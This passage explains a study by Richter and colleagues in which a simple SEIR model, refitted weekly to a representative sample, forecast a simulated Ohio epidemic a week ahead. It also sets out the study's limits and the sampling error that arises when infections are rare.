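The Ohio simulation was harder to forecast because its people mix in homes, schools and workplaces, which an SEIR model ignores. The estimated parameters changed from week to week, but the seven-day forecasts stayed close to the simulated epidemic. Forecasts of the susceptible and recovered shares were closest, partly because these shares usually change slowly over a week. Forecasts of current infections drifted further before the next week's data corrected them.

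The researchers could also predict some bad forecasts by comparing the parameters fitted to two consecutive weeks. When these differed strongly, forecasts for the next one and two weeks tended to be worse. Similar parameters were a less reliable sign of forecast accuracy, because transmission could still change after the last observation. The researchers repeated this test with 100 different samples of people, but all the samples came from the same simulated epidemic.

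The result shows that a simple model, refitted often to a representative sample, can follow a much more complicated epidemic for a week at a time. The researchers didn't run a competing forecast from case counts or hospital admissions, so the result doesn't show whether such a sample would forecast better than those data. Their simulation also had no vaccination or policy changes.

The sample was also unrealistically good. The researchers knew exactly when each person caught the virus and became infectious, whereas real tests would show only that infection happened between two dates. RAPIDD's organisers had degraded their simulated records to avoid such an advantage. Richter and colleagues point to an earlier study of a real Ebola outbreak that used a related method with only approximate dates, which suggests that exact dates may not be essential.

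Sample size would be a problem early in an outbreak. If 1% of the population is infectious, a sample of 5,000 contains about 50 infectious people, and chance gives that count a standard deviation of 14% of its expected value. At 0.1%, the sample contains about five, and the standard deviation rises to 45%. Richter and colleagues therefore expect conventional surveillance to remain important when infections are rare, but they don't settle how to combine it with the sample.
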